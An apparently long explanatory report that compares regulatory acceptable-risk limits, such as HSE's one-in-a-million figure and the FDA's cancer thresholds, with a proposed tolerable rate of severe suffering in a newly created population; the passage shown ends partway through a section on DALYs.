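# Acceptable-risk limits in safety regulation as a model for tolerable suffering rates

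## What a risk limit is and what a tolerable suffering rate would be

Safety regulators cannot make a chemical works or a nuclear reactor perfectly safe, so they limit the chance of death that any one person may face from it. They also set a much lower level of risk, below which they stop asking for improvements. In Britain that lower level is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and how well their lives should go, has a similar problem, because any large new population will almost certainly include some people whose lives are terrible. Can the regulators' numbers help us decide how many such lives would be too many?

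Suppose some founders plan a settlement for ten million people who will exist only if the plan goes ahead. The founders have good reason to think that nearly all of them will live well, but they also expect severe suffering to dominate one life in a million, or ten lives in all. A regulator may let a factory run even though it exposes each neighbour to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. May the founders go ahead on the same terms?

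### Individual risk, risk limits and population risk

Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person suffers a stated harm, per year or per lifetime. Suppose a small factory has 50 workers and 2,000 neighbours. This year, each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident there, and each neighbour has a 1 in a million chance of dying from an explosion or a leak. A statement of risk has to include both the harm and the period. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of risks from work, wrote in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that a risk is, strictly, the probability of a specified undesirable event in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation.

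Leaving the time period out of a risk limit can mislead badly. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over an 80-year life. The founders of the settlement count whole lives, so if they copied "one in a million" without "a year", they would hold themselves to a limit about eighty times stricter than the regulator's.

A risk limit is the highest individual risk that a regulator will permit. HSE put it at around 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for any member of the public exposed to a large industrial plant, based mainly on the risks that people in Britain already ran. The negligible level is a risk so low that a regulator asks for no further action. HSE put that at 1 in a million a year, which is roughly a person's chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE preferred the phrase "broadly acceptable" and granted that such a risk is "not altogether negligible".

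Population risk is the expected number of victims, which is the individual risk multiplied by the number of people exposed. The 50 workers contribute 0.005 deaths a year and the 2,000 neighbours 0.002, so the factory would be expected to kill about one person every 140 years. If each neighbour faced the maximum permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll among neighbours alone would be 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years, even though nobody's risk exceeded the limit. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the general statement of its method, HSE accepted that low risks to each person can add up to a total that society will not tolerate.

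### Tolerable and acceptable

HSE began its 1992 account of risk by stating that "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." People who tolerate a risk are willing to live with it for certain benefits and trust that somebody is controlling it properly. They keep it under review and reduce it further if and when they can. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, kept the wording almost unchanged in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

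In the factory, the worker's risk of 1 in 10,000 is tolerable in this sense. It is below the limit but well above the negligible level, so the owner must keep looking for ways to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The neighbour's risk of 1 in a million is at the edge of the broadly acceptable range, and inspectors will normally not press the owner to reduce it. The owner still has a legal duty to do so as far as is reasonably practicable, because, as ONR points out, that duty applies at every level of risk. No law requires a risk to be tolerable. ONR treats tolerability as a policy for deciding where its inspectors should put their effort.

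If the founders borrow the regulator's figure, they do not acquire a quota of ten miserable lives, since British operators have never had a quota of deaths. In 2001 HSE added that the willingness to live with a tolerable risk belongs to society as a whole, so some people may still object to taking the risk or to having others impose it on them. Likewise, people would put up with a tolerable suffering rate for a reason, though some of them would still think it wrong.

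### Suffering rates and created populations

Severe suffering is suffering bad enough to put in doubt whether a life is worth living for the one who lives it. This definition follows the philosopher Erik Magnusson's account of "catastrophic harm" in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* (2022), which examines the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Magnusson sets a high bar. He argues that many people would think it a mistake for a cancer patient to take a drug that would very probably cure him but would also erase all memory of his family and friends. This suggests that a life with cancer can still be well worth having.

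A lower bar for what counts gives a much higher rate. Chad Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, counts harms that make a life "not worth initiating" even if it remains worth living, among them debilitating chronic pain, rape, severe abuse and death in early childhood. American statistics for the harms on Vance's list add up to 81.2 per cent of births, which Vance cuts to "at least 25%" to allow for overlap. About a quarter of the 81.2 points come from harms the child will do to other people, such as murder or beating a partner, rather than harms the child will suffer. Magnusson, using the stricter definition, thinks the chance of a life not worth having is normally extremely low. The two estimates differ largely because they count different things, so founders cannot state their rate until they have settled on a definition.

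A suffering rate is the share of lives in a population that contain severe suffering. A created population consists of sentient beings who exist only because of the decision being judged. Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* illustrates the idea with a button that creates Eve, who lives for sixty years in happiness and without suffering. Pressing it neither harms nor benefits anyone who exists independently. In a companion case, the button creates Miserable Zeke. The settlement is like such a button for ten million people, except that nobody knows which of them will have lives like Zeke's.

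A tolerable suffering rate is the highest suffering rate at which people think it permissible to create a population. People disagree about this rate for reasons that calculation can't settle. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. According to a *Summary* of his paper "The weight of suffering", the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines one such view, that a person can suffer so much over a lifetime that no number of happy lives created alongside can make up for it. Simon Knutsson goes further, holding that adding beings never makes things better in itself, so the best population size is zero.

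Growth-oriented views, by contrast, treat creating many more good lives as a great good. They usually rest on the total view, which *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online guide to utilitarianism, defines as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Derek Parfit (2017) judged that a future without people would probably be "very much worse", given what they could achieve in the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

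Both parties could agree to a rate because it gives the growth-oriented party permission to create a very large population and the suffering-focused party a ceiling that no amount of happiness can justify exceeding. Regulators' practice provides a precedent for such a ceiling. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, William Holmes, an HSE official giving his personal views, distinguishes standards that weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit from standards that start from each individual's unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The second kind may lead to a maximum risk above which nobody may be exposed, "whatever the benefits".

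Neither party gets what it would choose. Someone who agrees with Knutsson will think that no rate above zero makes the settlement a good idea, and someone who holds the total view would allow a rate far above one in a million so long as happiness outweighed misery overall. But someone who agrees with Knutsson might still tolerate a rate, in HSE's sense of the word, if the likely alternative were a settlement with no ceiling. Growth-oriented thinkers have misgivings too. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* reports that the philosopher William MacAskill considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion the strongest objection to the view he favours. According to that conclusion, a world with any number of dreadful lives can be better than a smaller world in which everybody flourishes, provided that it also has enough lives barely worth living. A ceiling on the rate would rule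 out at least the worst worlds of this sort.

### Why the limits attract

A regulator's number has an advantage over one that two parties pick arbitrarily, because people argued about it in public and then lived with it for decades. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament would have something definite to respond to. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments and published all of them, and issued the revised edition after a second inquiry had examined the text. It later extended the method from reactors to work in general. Its current account of how it regulates still relies on the framework and describes the principles as unaltered.

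The limits also rest on HSE's admission that there is no such thing as "nil risk", which suits the founders' position. HSE's example was a person who stays at home to avoid one danger and risks a house fire instead. Magnusson makes a related point against philosophers who would forbid any action that carries a risk of catastrophic harm, however improbable. Such a rule would forbid having children, which some of its defenders welcome, but it would also forbid driving, flying and invasive surgery. If zero is impossible for any population with people in it, then demanding zero amounts to demanding that the population not exist, and anyone who rejects that demand has to propose another figure.

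### What the comparison assumes

The regulator's figure can guide the founders only if the harms are comparable. The limits on individual risk count deaths, and HSE proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly fatal ones. Even deaths are hard to compare with each other, and HSE warned in 1992 that treating a cancer late in life like a sudden death in an accident biases the comparison. A worker killed by a machine loses a life that was, as far as anyone knows, going well, whereas a settler in severe suffering still has a life, possibly a long one, whose value to them is in question. It is far from obvious that one case of severe suffering should count the same as one death, or that any fixed ratio between the two is right.

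The population also has to be comparable in more than size. When ONR assesses individual risk, it normally considers a hypothetical person in the most exposed position, such as someone living on the site boundary. A suffering rate is an average, so it can be low even when a minority fares very badly. Suppose that all ten of the settlement's victims come from a group of 10,000 people who carry the same inherited disease. Each member of the group then faces a chance of 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the average, while the settlement's rate remains one in a million. A regulator who looks for the most exposed person would notice the group's higher risk.

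HSE thought that a risk of one in a million a year does not worry people "provided there is a benefit to be gained" and somebody takes proper precautions. Magnusson shows why the benefit matters by imagining a button that, when pressed, has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving a stranger a major electric shock. Without a good reason to press it, even that remote chance is a strong reason not to. Regulators allow the benefit and the risk to fall on different people. HSE's own example is a dam, which endangers people who live nearby for the benefit of people further away. But the dam's neighbours usually share in the electricity or the water. In the settlement, the benefit to those at risk is life itself, and for the ten who suffer severely it is by definition doubtful whether life is a benefit.

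Finally, the people a regulator protects, such as a factory's workers and neighbours, would exist even if the factory had never opened, so one can ask whether it left them worse off. The settlers would not exist without the decision that imposes the risk on them. This raises the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it. The problem is not simply that the settlers belong to the future, because nuclear regulators already plan for people not yet alive. HSE recorded a long-standing policy of protecting individuals in the foreseeable future to at least the present standard. The settlers also cannot be consulted, because they do not exist when the founders decide, whereas HSE wrote its document in the belief that the final judgement on a risk belongs to "the people who have to bear the risks".

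### What is borrowed and what is new

A search for published work that carries a safety regulator's limit all the way across to a suffering rate turned up none. Several authors have covered part of the distance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the British nuclear figures, unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, as an example for a new industry, but the harm in that example is still death. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) has a formula for the "net suffering risk" of creating artificial minds:

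$$\text{net suffering risk} = p(C) \times n \times d$$

Here $p(C)$ is the probability that a type of AI system is conscious, $n$ the number of such systems and $d$ the degree of suffering they might undergo. The formula gives population risk weighted by severity, but it has no upper limit. Magnusson compares the risk of having a child with the risks of driving and flying but gives no number for any of them. Vance comes closest to setting a limit and would permit procreation if the risk of severe harm to the child became "negligible", as it is when a sober and attentive person drives a car, but gives no figure either.

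This report borrows its definitions of individual risk, tolerability and catastrophic harm, as well as the limits. The tolerable suffering rate is new, as are the factory and settlement examples and every calculation that relates a regulator's figure to a share of lives. HSE has only ever proposed applying its one-in-a-million figure to the risk of death.

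## Choosing a regulatory limit and tracing its number

Regulators use several safety limits that disagree, so anyone borrowing one has to choose. Even "one in a million" has two meanings. In British safety regulation it is the annual chance of dying, and in American food regulation it is the lifetime chance of getting cancer. The reasons behind the numbers also differ, and they matter more to the settlement's founders than the numbers do. HSE based its limit for workers on the risks miners and roofers already tolerated, which may tell us little about people who do not exist yet and so have never run a risk.

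### The main limits

The table below lists the limits that writers on risk cite most often. The British rows follow HSE. The American rows draw mainly on two papers. *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) collects the cancer risks that federal rules leave in place, and *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) criticizes the cut-offs below which agencies ignore a risk. Four American agencies appear in the table or the history behind it: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

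| Limit | Harm | Time base | Who is protected | Reason for the number | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (HSE) | Death | Year | Workers | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept | In use as a guideline |
| 1 in 10,000 (HSE) | Death | Year | Any member of the public near a large plant | Ten times stricter than for workers; about the same as the risk from traffic | In use as a guideline |
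| 1 in a million (HSE) | Death | Year | Workers and public | Tiny beside the ordinary risks of life | In use as a guideline |
| 1 in a million (FDA) | Cancer | Lifetime | People who eat meat from animals treated with drugs | Close to zero, but high enough to allow useful drugs | Adopted 1977, final rule 1987 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million (EPA) | Cancer | Lifetime | The person with the highest reasonable exposure to a waste site | Leaves room for cost and local conditions | In regulations since 1990 |
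| 1 in 1,000 (Supreme Court, benzene case) | Cancer | Lifetime | Workers | A reasonable person might call it significant | Precedent since 1980 |
| 0.1% of the cancer deaths from all other causes (NRC) | Death from cancer | Year | People living within 10 miles of a reactor | No significant addition to existing risk | Policy since 1986 |

To compare these limits, the founders would have to convert them all to lifetime risks. Suppose, for comparison only, that one life of severe suffering counts the same as one death or one cancer. HSE's limit for the public, applied over 80 years, would then allow about 80,000 such lives among ten million settlers. The benzene figure would allow 10,000. The NRC's goal, which Sadowitz and Graham convert to about 1.4 in 10,000 per lifetime, would allow 1,400, and HSE's negligible level about 800. EPA's range would allow between 1,000 and ten, and the FDA's figure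 would allow ten. So when the founders speak of one life in a million, they are using the FDA's number, not HSE's.

The British limits are still in force with the same figures, though HSE described them in 2001 as "merely guidelines". Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that no law lays them down, although chemical sites that use their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict. The government thinks the nuclear industry may be applying the framework too rigidly, and in March 2026 it told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret it. The panel was to report by June 2026, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers wondered in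 *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* whether the drive for proportionality would set the government against the regulator.

The NRC's goal is also current. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh's history for the agency, follows the goal through to the rules for the newest reactor designs. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to modernise its separate rules on radiation protection while reaffirming its existing safety standards. The evidence that the two remaining cancer limits are in use is older, as Adler described both as working rules in 2007. EPA would have to amend its regulations to change its range, and the benzene ruling binds OSHA until Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise.

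### What British workers and drivers already put up with

HSE began with a list of everyday dangers. In its 1992 account, it put the yearly risk of death at about 1 in 100 for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, 1 in 1,000 for the riskier jobs in mining, 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning.

HSE took its limit for workers from the top of the range of risks already found in industry. Groups such as faceworkers in mines, offshore oil workers and roofers ran a risk of around 1 in 1,000 a year, and only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran more. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made the level hard to estimate, but thought it "reasonable" to draw the line at 1 in 1,000 because no other substantial group ordinarily accepted a higher risk.

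The argument for the public's limit is weaker. HSE wrote that it "seems clear" that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter than the limit for workers, which gave 1 in 10,000. It observed only afterwards that this happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. So the traffic figure supports the limit, but HSE derived the limit from the factor of ten, which rests on judgement. HSE treated the public more strictly because people demand much lower levels of risk from dangers that others impose on them than from those they choose. Nobody in the settlement will have chosen the risk of a terrible life, so the limit for workers is a poor candidate.

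Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, had wanted tighter numbers and suggested an average risk of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on who is counted. An operator could lower it by including temporary staff, or workers who never go near the radiation, without making the people in danger any safer. The same objection applies to a suffering rate, which is also an average. The founders could halve theirs by adding ten million more settlers who were certain to be happy.

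Barnes also suggested 1 in 100,000 a year as the highest acceptable risk to any member of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because the designers of a new station could achieve it. HSE is also stricter about new building in its planning advice. It advises against most significant housing developments near a chemical works if a resident would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of what it will tolerate for people who already live beside a plant. It explained that refusing permission is cheap compared with changing existing homes and factories. The settlement has not been built yet either, so the stricter figure is the closer precedent.

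HSE justified the negligible level by comparing it with a person's total risk of dying. A British man of 20 had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 a 1 in 65 chance, so an added risk of one in a million would make almost no difference to either. In 2001 HSE added that activities carrying such small risks can make the people exposed to them safer overall. Electricity, for example, kills about one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by lighting and heating homes and powering life-support machines.

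This second reason, like the comparison with a man of 20 or 60, works only for people who had a risk of dying before the electricity arrived. Even for people who already exist, the comparisons soon go out of date. By 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. All three were well below the limit that HSE had taken from the riskiest jobs, and HSE remarked that its limits "rarely bite". If HSE had reset the limit in 2000 to the average risk in the most dangerous of these sectors, it would have been about thirteen times stricter. A limit based on existing risks therefore depends on how dangerous life is when the limit is set, and a society used to more suffering would permit more of it by the same method.

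### A legal zero and a number to stand in for it

American food law began with a limit of zero for additives that cause cancer. The Delaney Clause, which Congress applied to food additives in 1958, to colourings in 1960 and later to animal drugs, provides that no additive is safe if tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. It has no threshold and does not allow regulators to weigh benefits.

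Congress made one exception, for drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster although it was a known carcinogen. The FDA could approve such a drug if a test it prescribed found "no residue" in the meat. But tests become more sensitive over time, so a newer test may find residue in meat where an older one found none. The FDA therefore had to decide how sensitive a test needed to be, and it turned to a paper by two scientists at the National Cancer Institute.

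A food scare prompted that paper. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, inspectors found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries, and the health secretary advised Americans not to buy any. The government then asked the institute for a way to decide which doses of a carcinogen were safe. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, Mantel and Bryan (1961) replied that answering the question required first naming "some level of permissible risk, no matter how small". They used 1 in 100 million as an example and called it "virtual safety".

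No laboratory could test directly for a risk of 1 in 100 million, because it would need about 100 million animals to expect a single tumour. Mantel and Bryan proposed a calculation instead. The experimenter gives animals much higher doses, counts the tumours, and takes the highest risk consistent with that count at 99 per cent statistical assurance. The experimenter then extrapolates to lower doses along a deliberately shallow curve, so that the estimated risk falls slowly with dose and the calculation errs on the side of caution. The "virtually safe" dose is the one at which the curve reaches 1 in 100 million. Mantel and Bryan called the target, the level of assurance and the slope arbitrary, and they expected that others might choose differently as circumstances changed.

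In July 1973 the FDA proposed the method and the number together in a *Federal Register* notice. A test would be good enough if it could detect the residue that corresponded to a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million. Meat that passed would count as having no residue. The agency called the level "arbitrary but conservative".

The final rule of February 1977 raised the permitted lifetime cancer risk a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, but kept the FDA's old mathematical model. It set one in a million as the maximum risk "to be used in the Mantel-Bryan calculation". Sadowitz and Graham connect the higher limit with the FDA's move to a more cautious model, which would make it look as if the stricter model offset the higher limit, but the 1977 text does not support that connection. The agency defended the new level as being "of insignificant public health concern" and noted that the risk of dying in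 a road accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year. This compared an annual risk with a lifetime one. Over 70 years, the road risk would be about 1 in 57.

The FDA gave its fullest explanation when it proposed the rule again in March 1979. Many people had complained that 1 in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the agency agreed that it ruled out useful products without doing much for public health. It wrote that the level should be as high as possible without significantly increasing the risk of cancer, so that farmers and food companies could use the substances Congress had meant to allow. Outside proposals ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency found it "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and chose the more cautious limit. Among ten million settlers, that limit would allow ten deaths, compared with a thousand at 1 in 10,000.

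### Kelly's search for the origin

By the late 1980s the number had spread far beyond meat. The toxicologist Kathryn Kelly tried to find out where it had come from. *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991; 10⁻⁶ is one in a million) describes calls to the White House, EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of EPA and many others. Almost nobody knew, and none of the agencies could cite a source. Someone at a federal agency said, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." One person thought the figure came from the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed that people just liked the phrase.

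Kelly traced the number to the DES rules and from there to Mantel, who told her that he and Bryan had "just pulled it out of a hat". The *Federal Register* confirms this sequence and its dates, and Mantel and Bryan were almost as frank about the number's origin in their 1961 paper.

Kelly also reports that the FDA received only two comments on the proposed rules, whereas the 1979 notice refers to "many comments" against the level of 1 in 100 million. Both could be true if her two comments answered a later request about the new figure, but the agency's own record is the better evidence on the 1973 proposal, and it shows a dispute. She calls one in a million "completely arbitrary". That description fits the figure Mantel and Bryan chose, but the FDA argued for its figure from two stated aims. Its reasons ruled out 1 in 100 million as too strict and very high risks as too dangerous. They left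 a hundredfold range in between, and the agency relied on caution to choose a limit within it.

Third, Kelly argues that the FDA meant one in a million as "essentially zero", a level below which it would not look, and that other agencies later mistook it for the highest acceptable risk. In her comparison, an official who cannot tell whether a car is completely still treats one mile an hour as stationary, and others then make that the speed limit. The comparison fits what happened at many waste sites. But the FDA itself called the level "acceptable" in both 1973 and 1979, and it chose the number partly to let products through, so it had blurred the distinction before anyone else did.

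The confusion can also mislead the founders. If they take one life in a million to mean "too few to think about", they can stop there, but if they take it to mean "the most we could defend", they have to defend it and still ask whether they could do better.

### When the law really means zero

In the 1980s the FDA tried to extend its stand-in for zero to colourings, by allowing those whose cancer risk was below one in a million. A federal appeals court stopped it in 1987, ruling that Congress had required zero risk from colourings, with no exception for trivial risks. A 1979 ruling had let the agency ignore trivial risks, but only where Congress had not said otherwise.

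The law let EPA balance the risk of a carcinogenic pesticide residue on raw food against the benefits to farmers and consumers. If processing concentrated the residue, the Delaney Clause applied and the permitted risk was zero, so the same pesticide could be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato sauce. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences recommended a single standard of negligible risk for raw and processed food, and EPA adopted a limit of one in a million. Sadowitz and Graham recount that a court rejected that too, in 1992, because it was incompatible with the clause.

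In 1995, Congress was considering several replacements for the Delaney Clause's rule on pesticide residues. One would have set a fixed risk limit of one in a million regardless of benefits, and another would have allowed more than a negligible risk to maintain a plentiful food supply. The administration preferred a verbal standard to a numerical one, and Congress adopted a verbal standard in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" for both raw and processed food. The House committee that reported the bill understood EPA to treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible, so the old number remained in use under the new wording.

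The clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to revoke its approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a process that the agency says does not occur in humans.

The courts' reasoning has a close parallel in the dispute over the settlement. Someone who holds that there should be no lives of severe suffering has in effect adopted a Delaney Clause. An official who offers that person one in a million and calls it zero will be told, as the FDA was in 1987, that the rule makes no exception for very small risks. Congress had the power to change the law, and in 1996 it changed part of it. The founders could similarly try to persuade the suffering-focused party to accept a rule other than zero, openly and as a compromise.

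### Waste sites, benzene and the cost of control

EPA's range comes from Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Its 1986 manual aimed for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and the 1990 regulations raised the lower end to one in a million. The regulations call that figure a "point of departure", from which officials may move towards 1 in 10,000, or in some circumstances beyond it, as the site requires. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped draft the rule and who explained that a single strict number would have left fewer remedies to choose from. The range exists because cleaning up costs money and sites differ. Kelly also cites a review of 132 federal cancer decisions, which put the level that agencies accepted in practice at about 1 in 10,000, the lenient end of the range.

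Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, as Sadowitz and Graham explain, EPA must protect the person most exposed to a factory's emissions against a risk above 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost. It must then reduce the risk to below 1 in a million for as many people as possible, and at this stage it may consider cost and feasibility.

They also point out that EPA applied the one-in-a-million limit differently after taking it from the FDA. The FDA had used it to protect some 200 million people who ate ordinary amounts of meat. Several EPA offices applied it to a single hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure, which is much stricter because everyone else's risk must then be far lower.

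In the 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA had to show a risk to be "significant" before regulating it. OSHA had proposed in 1977 to cut workers' exposure to carcinogens to the lowest level that was technically and economically feasible, and companies that handled benzene, an industrial solvent, objected. Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might consider a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 significant but could not consider a risk of 1 in a billion significant. He did not rule on risks between those figures, and the Court did not set a limit of 1 in 1,000, although the case is often quoted as if it had.

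Stevens gave 1 in 1,000 as an example of a risk bad enough for the government to act on. OSHA later adopted the figure as its usual benchmark, and labour groups complained that some people were reading it as the level below which a risk did not matter. Founders who cited the benzene case to support a suffering rate of 1 in 1,000 would be making the same mistake.

American regulators also differ in how they apply their limits. In 1993 the NRC and EPA compared their methods and found that EPA tends to set ambitious limits and then grant exceptions, whereas the NRC tends to set lenient ones and then push operators to do better. British practice resembles the NRC's, because it requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators designed the lenient figures in the table to be used with this pressure to reduce risk further, so borrowing a figure alone gives a much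 weaker standard than the one the regulator enforces.

### A tenth of one per cent

The NRC turned a comparison with existing risks into a formula. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged it to state how safe a reactor had to be, and several groups made proposals. The committee's own proposal, in 1980, compared nuclear power with coal, the main rival source of electricity. Pollution from coal would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. Starr, in a proposal linked to the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year, the level of routine risks that people normally accept. He also proposed a design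 target of 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards.

The NRC's 1982 draft held that no individual should bear "a significant additional risk to life and health" because of a nuclear plant. The NRC then defined "significant" numerically. The risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying from cancer from all other causes. A parallel goal applied the same percentage to sudden deaths in accidents. Adler puts the accident goal at 1 in 2 million a year, and the NRC put the cancer goal at about 2 in a million. The NRC tried the goals out for two years from 1983, without using them to license reactors, and adopted them in 1986.

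The draft policy averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. During the trial, the staff and the advisory committee came to prefer 10 miles, and the final policy used that distance. A wider circle includes many people who live too far away to be in much danger, so it lowers the average risk without making anyone safer. The NRC's history also records the committee's remark that this was a goal for individuals, since it did not account for how many people were affected.

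A percentage of the background has an advantage over a fixed number because it gets stricter as life gets safer. But the NRC's percentage limits what a plant adds to people's risk from everything else, and the settlers have no other risk, so their background is zero. Suppose that one life in a thousand among people now alive contained severe suffering. A tenth of one per cent of that rate would be one in a million, exactly what the founders expect, but the rate among people now alive is not the settlers' background.

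The NRC also found that the public may reject a risk limit even if experts consider the risk very small. In 1990 it tried to declare some radiation doses "below regulatory concern", at a level it estimated would cause about 3.5 cancers per 10,000 people over a lifetime. It gave up because of the many objections.

### Which reasons could apply to people who do not exist yet

Regulators have justified their numbers by comparison with risks people already bear, by the need for a stand-in for zero, or by the point at which further control costs too much. HSE's limits and the nuclear goal rest mainly on comparison, the FDA's figure mainly on the need for a stand-in, and EPA's range mainly on cost. Most also rely partly on another of these justifications. The FDA wanted its stand-in high enough to let useful drugs through, and HSE placed its negligible level where further spending on safety would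 be unreasonable. The benzene figure fits none of these categories, since Stevens simply appealed to what a reasonable person would think.

Comparison gives the founders the least help. It persuades a neighbour of a factory because the neighbour already faces other risks of death, such as those from driving and using gas, but settlers who do not exist face no such risks. The founders could instead compare them with people now alive, and argue that if parents may have children at the present suffering rate, a settlement with the same or a lower rate is no worse. That argument has some force, but its benchmark is a risk that parents impose on their children, whereas HSE looked for risks that people accepted for themselves. It also assumes that having children at the present rate is permissible, which the anti-natalists Magnusson discusses deny.

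A limit can stand in for zero even if nobody has borne the risk before. It requires only a goal of zero and an admission that nobody can guarantee it, and both make sense for people who do not exist yet. But the FDA's limit is not close enough to zero for this purpose. A risk of one in a million for each of 200 million meat-eaters allows up to 200 cancers, though the true toll was probably lower because the agency's assumptions were cautious. In a settlement of ten million, the same limit gives an expected ten lives of severe suffering, and if the cases are independent, the chance that nobody suffers severely is about 1 in 22,000. Mantel and Bryan's original limit of 1 in 100 million would raise that chance to roughly 90 per cent. A limit that stood in for zero would have to be at least that strict, and stricter for a larger settlement.

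Adler raises a more general doubt about such cut-offs. He argues that no moral theory, whether or not it judges actions by their consequences alone, gives an ideally rational and well-meaning decision-maker a reason to ignore a probability merely because it falls below some line. The best defence he finds is that cut-offs may save time for officials who cannot examine everything. An agency with thousands of chemicals to assess can plausibly use this defence, but the founders have only one decision to make about ten million lives, so they have time to look closely at the last ten.

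The remaining basis for a limit is cost, which can apply to people who do not exist yet. The founders can ask how much it would cost to lower the suffering rate further, for instance through medical screening, and at what point the money would do more good elsewhere. But cost alone cannot set a ceiling, because the stopping point moves with the price of prevention. If severe suffering were expensive to prevent, the permitted rate would be high. The founders could also bring the rate to zero by not building the settlement. How much they would give up by doing so depends on whether the happy lives that would never happen count as a loss, and the growth-oriented and suffering-focused parties disagree about that.

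## Converting a limit on deaths into a rate of severe suffering

A typical safety limit covers deaths in one year from one plant or one chemical, while a suffering rate covers severe suffering over a whole life from every cause. The founders of the settlement have to convert the harm, the period and the number of sources before they can apply a regulator's figure to ten million settlers. Converting just the period and the number of sources can change the number of terrible lives they allow by a factor of about 8,000.

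### Which lives to count

Limits on deaths also limit lesser harms. HSE pointed out in 1992 that every death comes with additional injuries and illnesses, some of which shorten people's lives. A plant whose risk of death is one in a million a year therefore harms more than one person in a million each year. If the founders allow one case of severe suffering wherever a regulator allows one death, they will be stricter than the regulator about harm that does not kill, by an amount that depends on how they count suffering.

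The simplest method is to use a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a life contains what Magnusson calls "catastrophic harm". In a passage about emergency brain surgery, Magnusson gives death, brain death and permanent paralysis as examples. Death and severe suffering thus fall into one category, and one death converts into one case of severe suffering.

This is convenient, but it hides large differences. Many paralysed people value their lives, and few people would think paralysis as bad as decades of agony. The criterion also has a sharp cutoff. Suppose the founders expect 100 lives just below the line. Improving 90 of them just enough to cross it would cut the suffering rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million, but leave almost as much misery in the settlement.

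### A millionth of a year

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a measure without such a cutoff, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). WHO's *Global health risks* defines it as the years people lose by dying early plus the years of healthy life they lose to illness and disability. To calculate the second part, statisticians multiply the length of an illness by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. A three-day stomach upset with a weight of 0.1 counts as about 0.0008 DALYs. A death at 40 counts as 40 DALYs if the person would otherwise have lived to 80.

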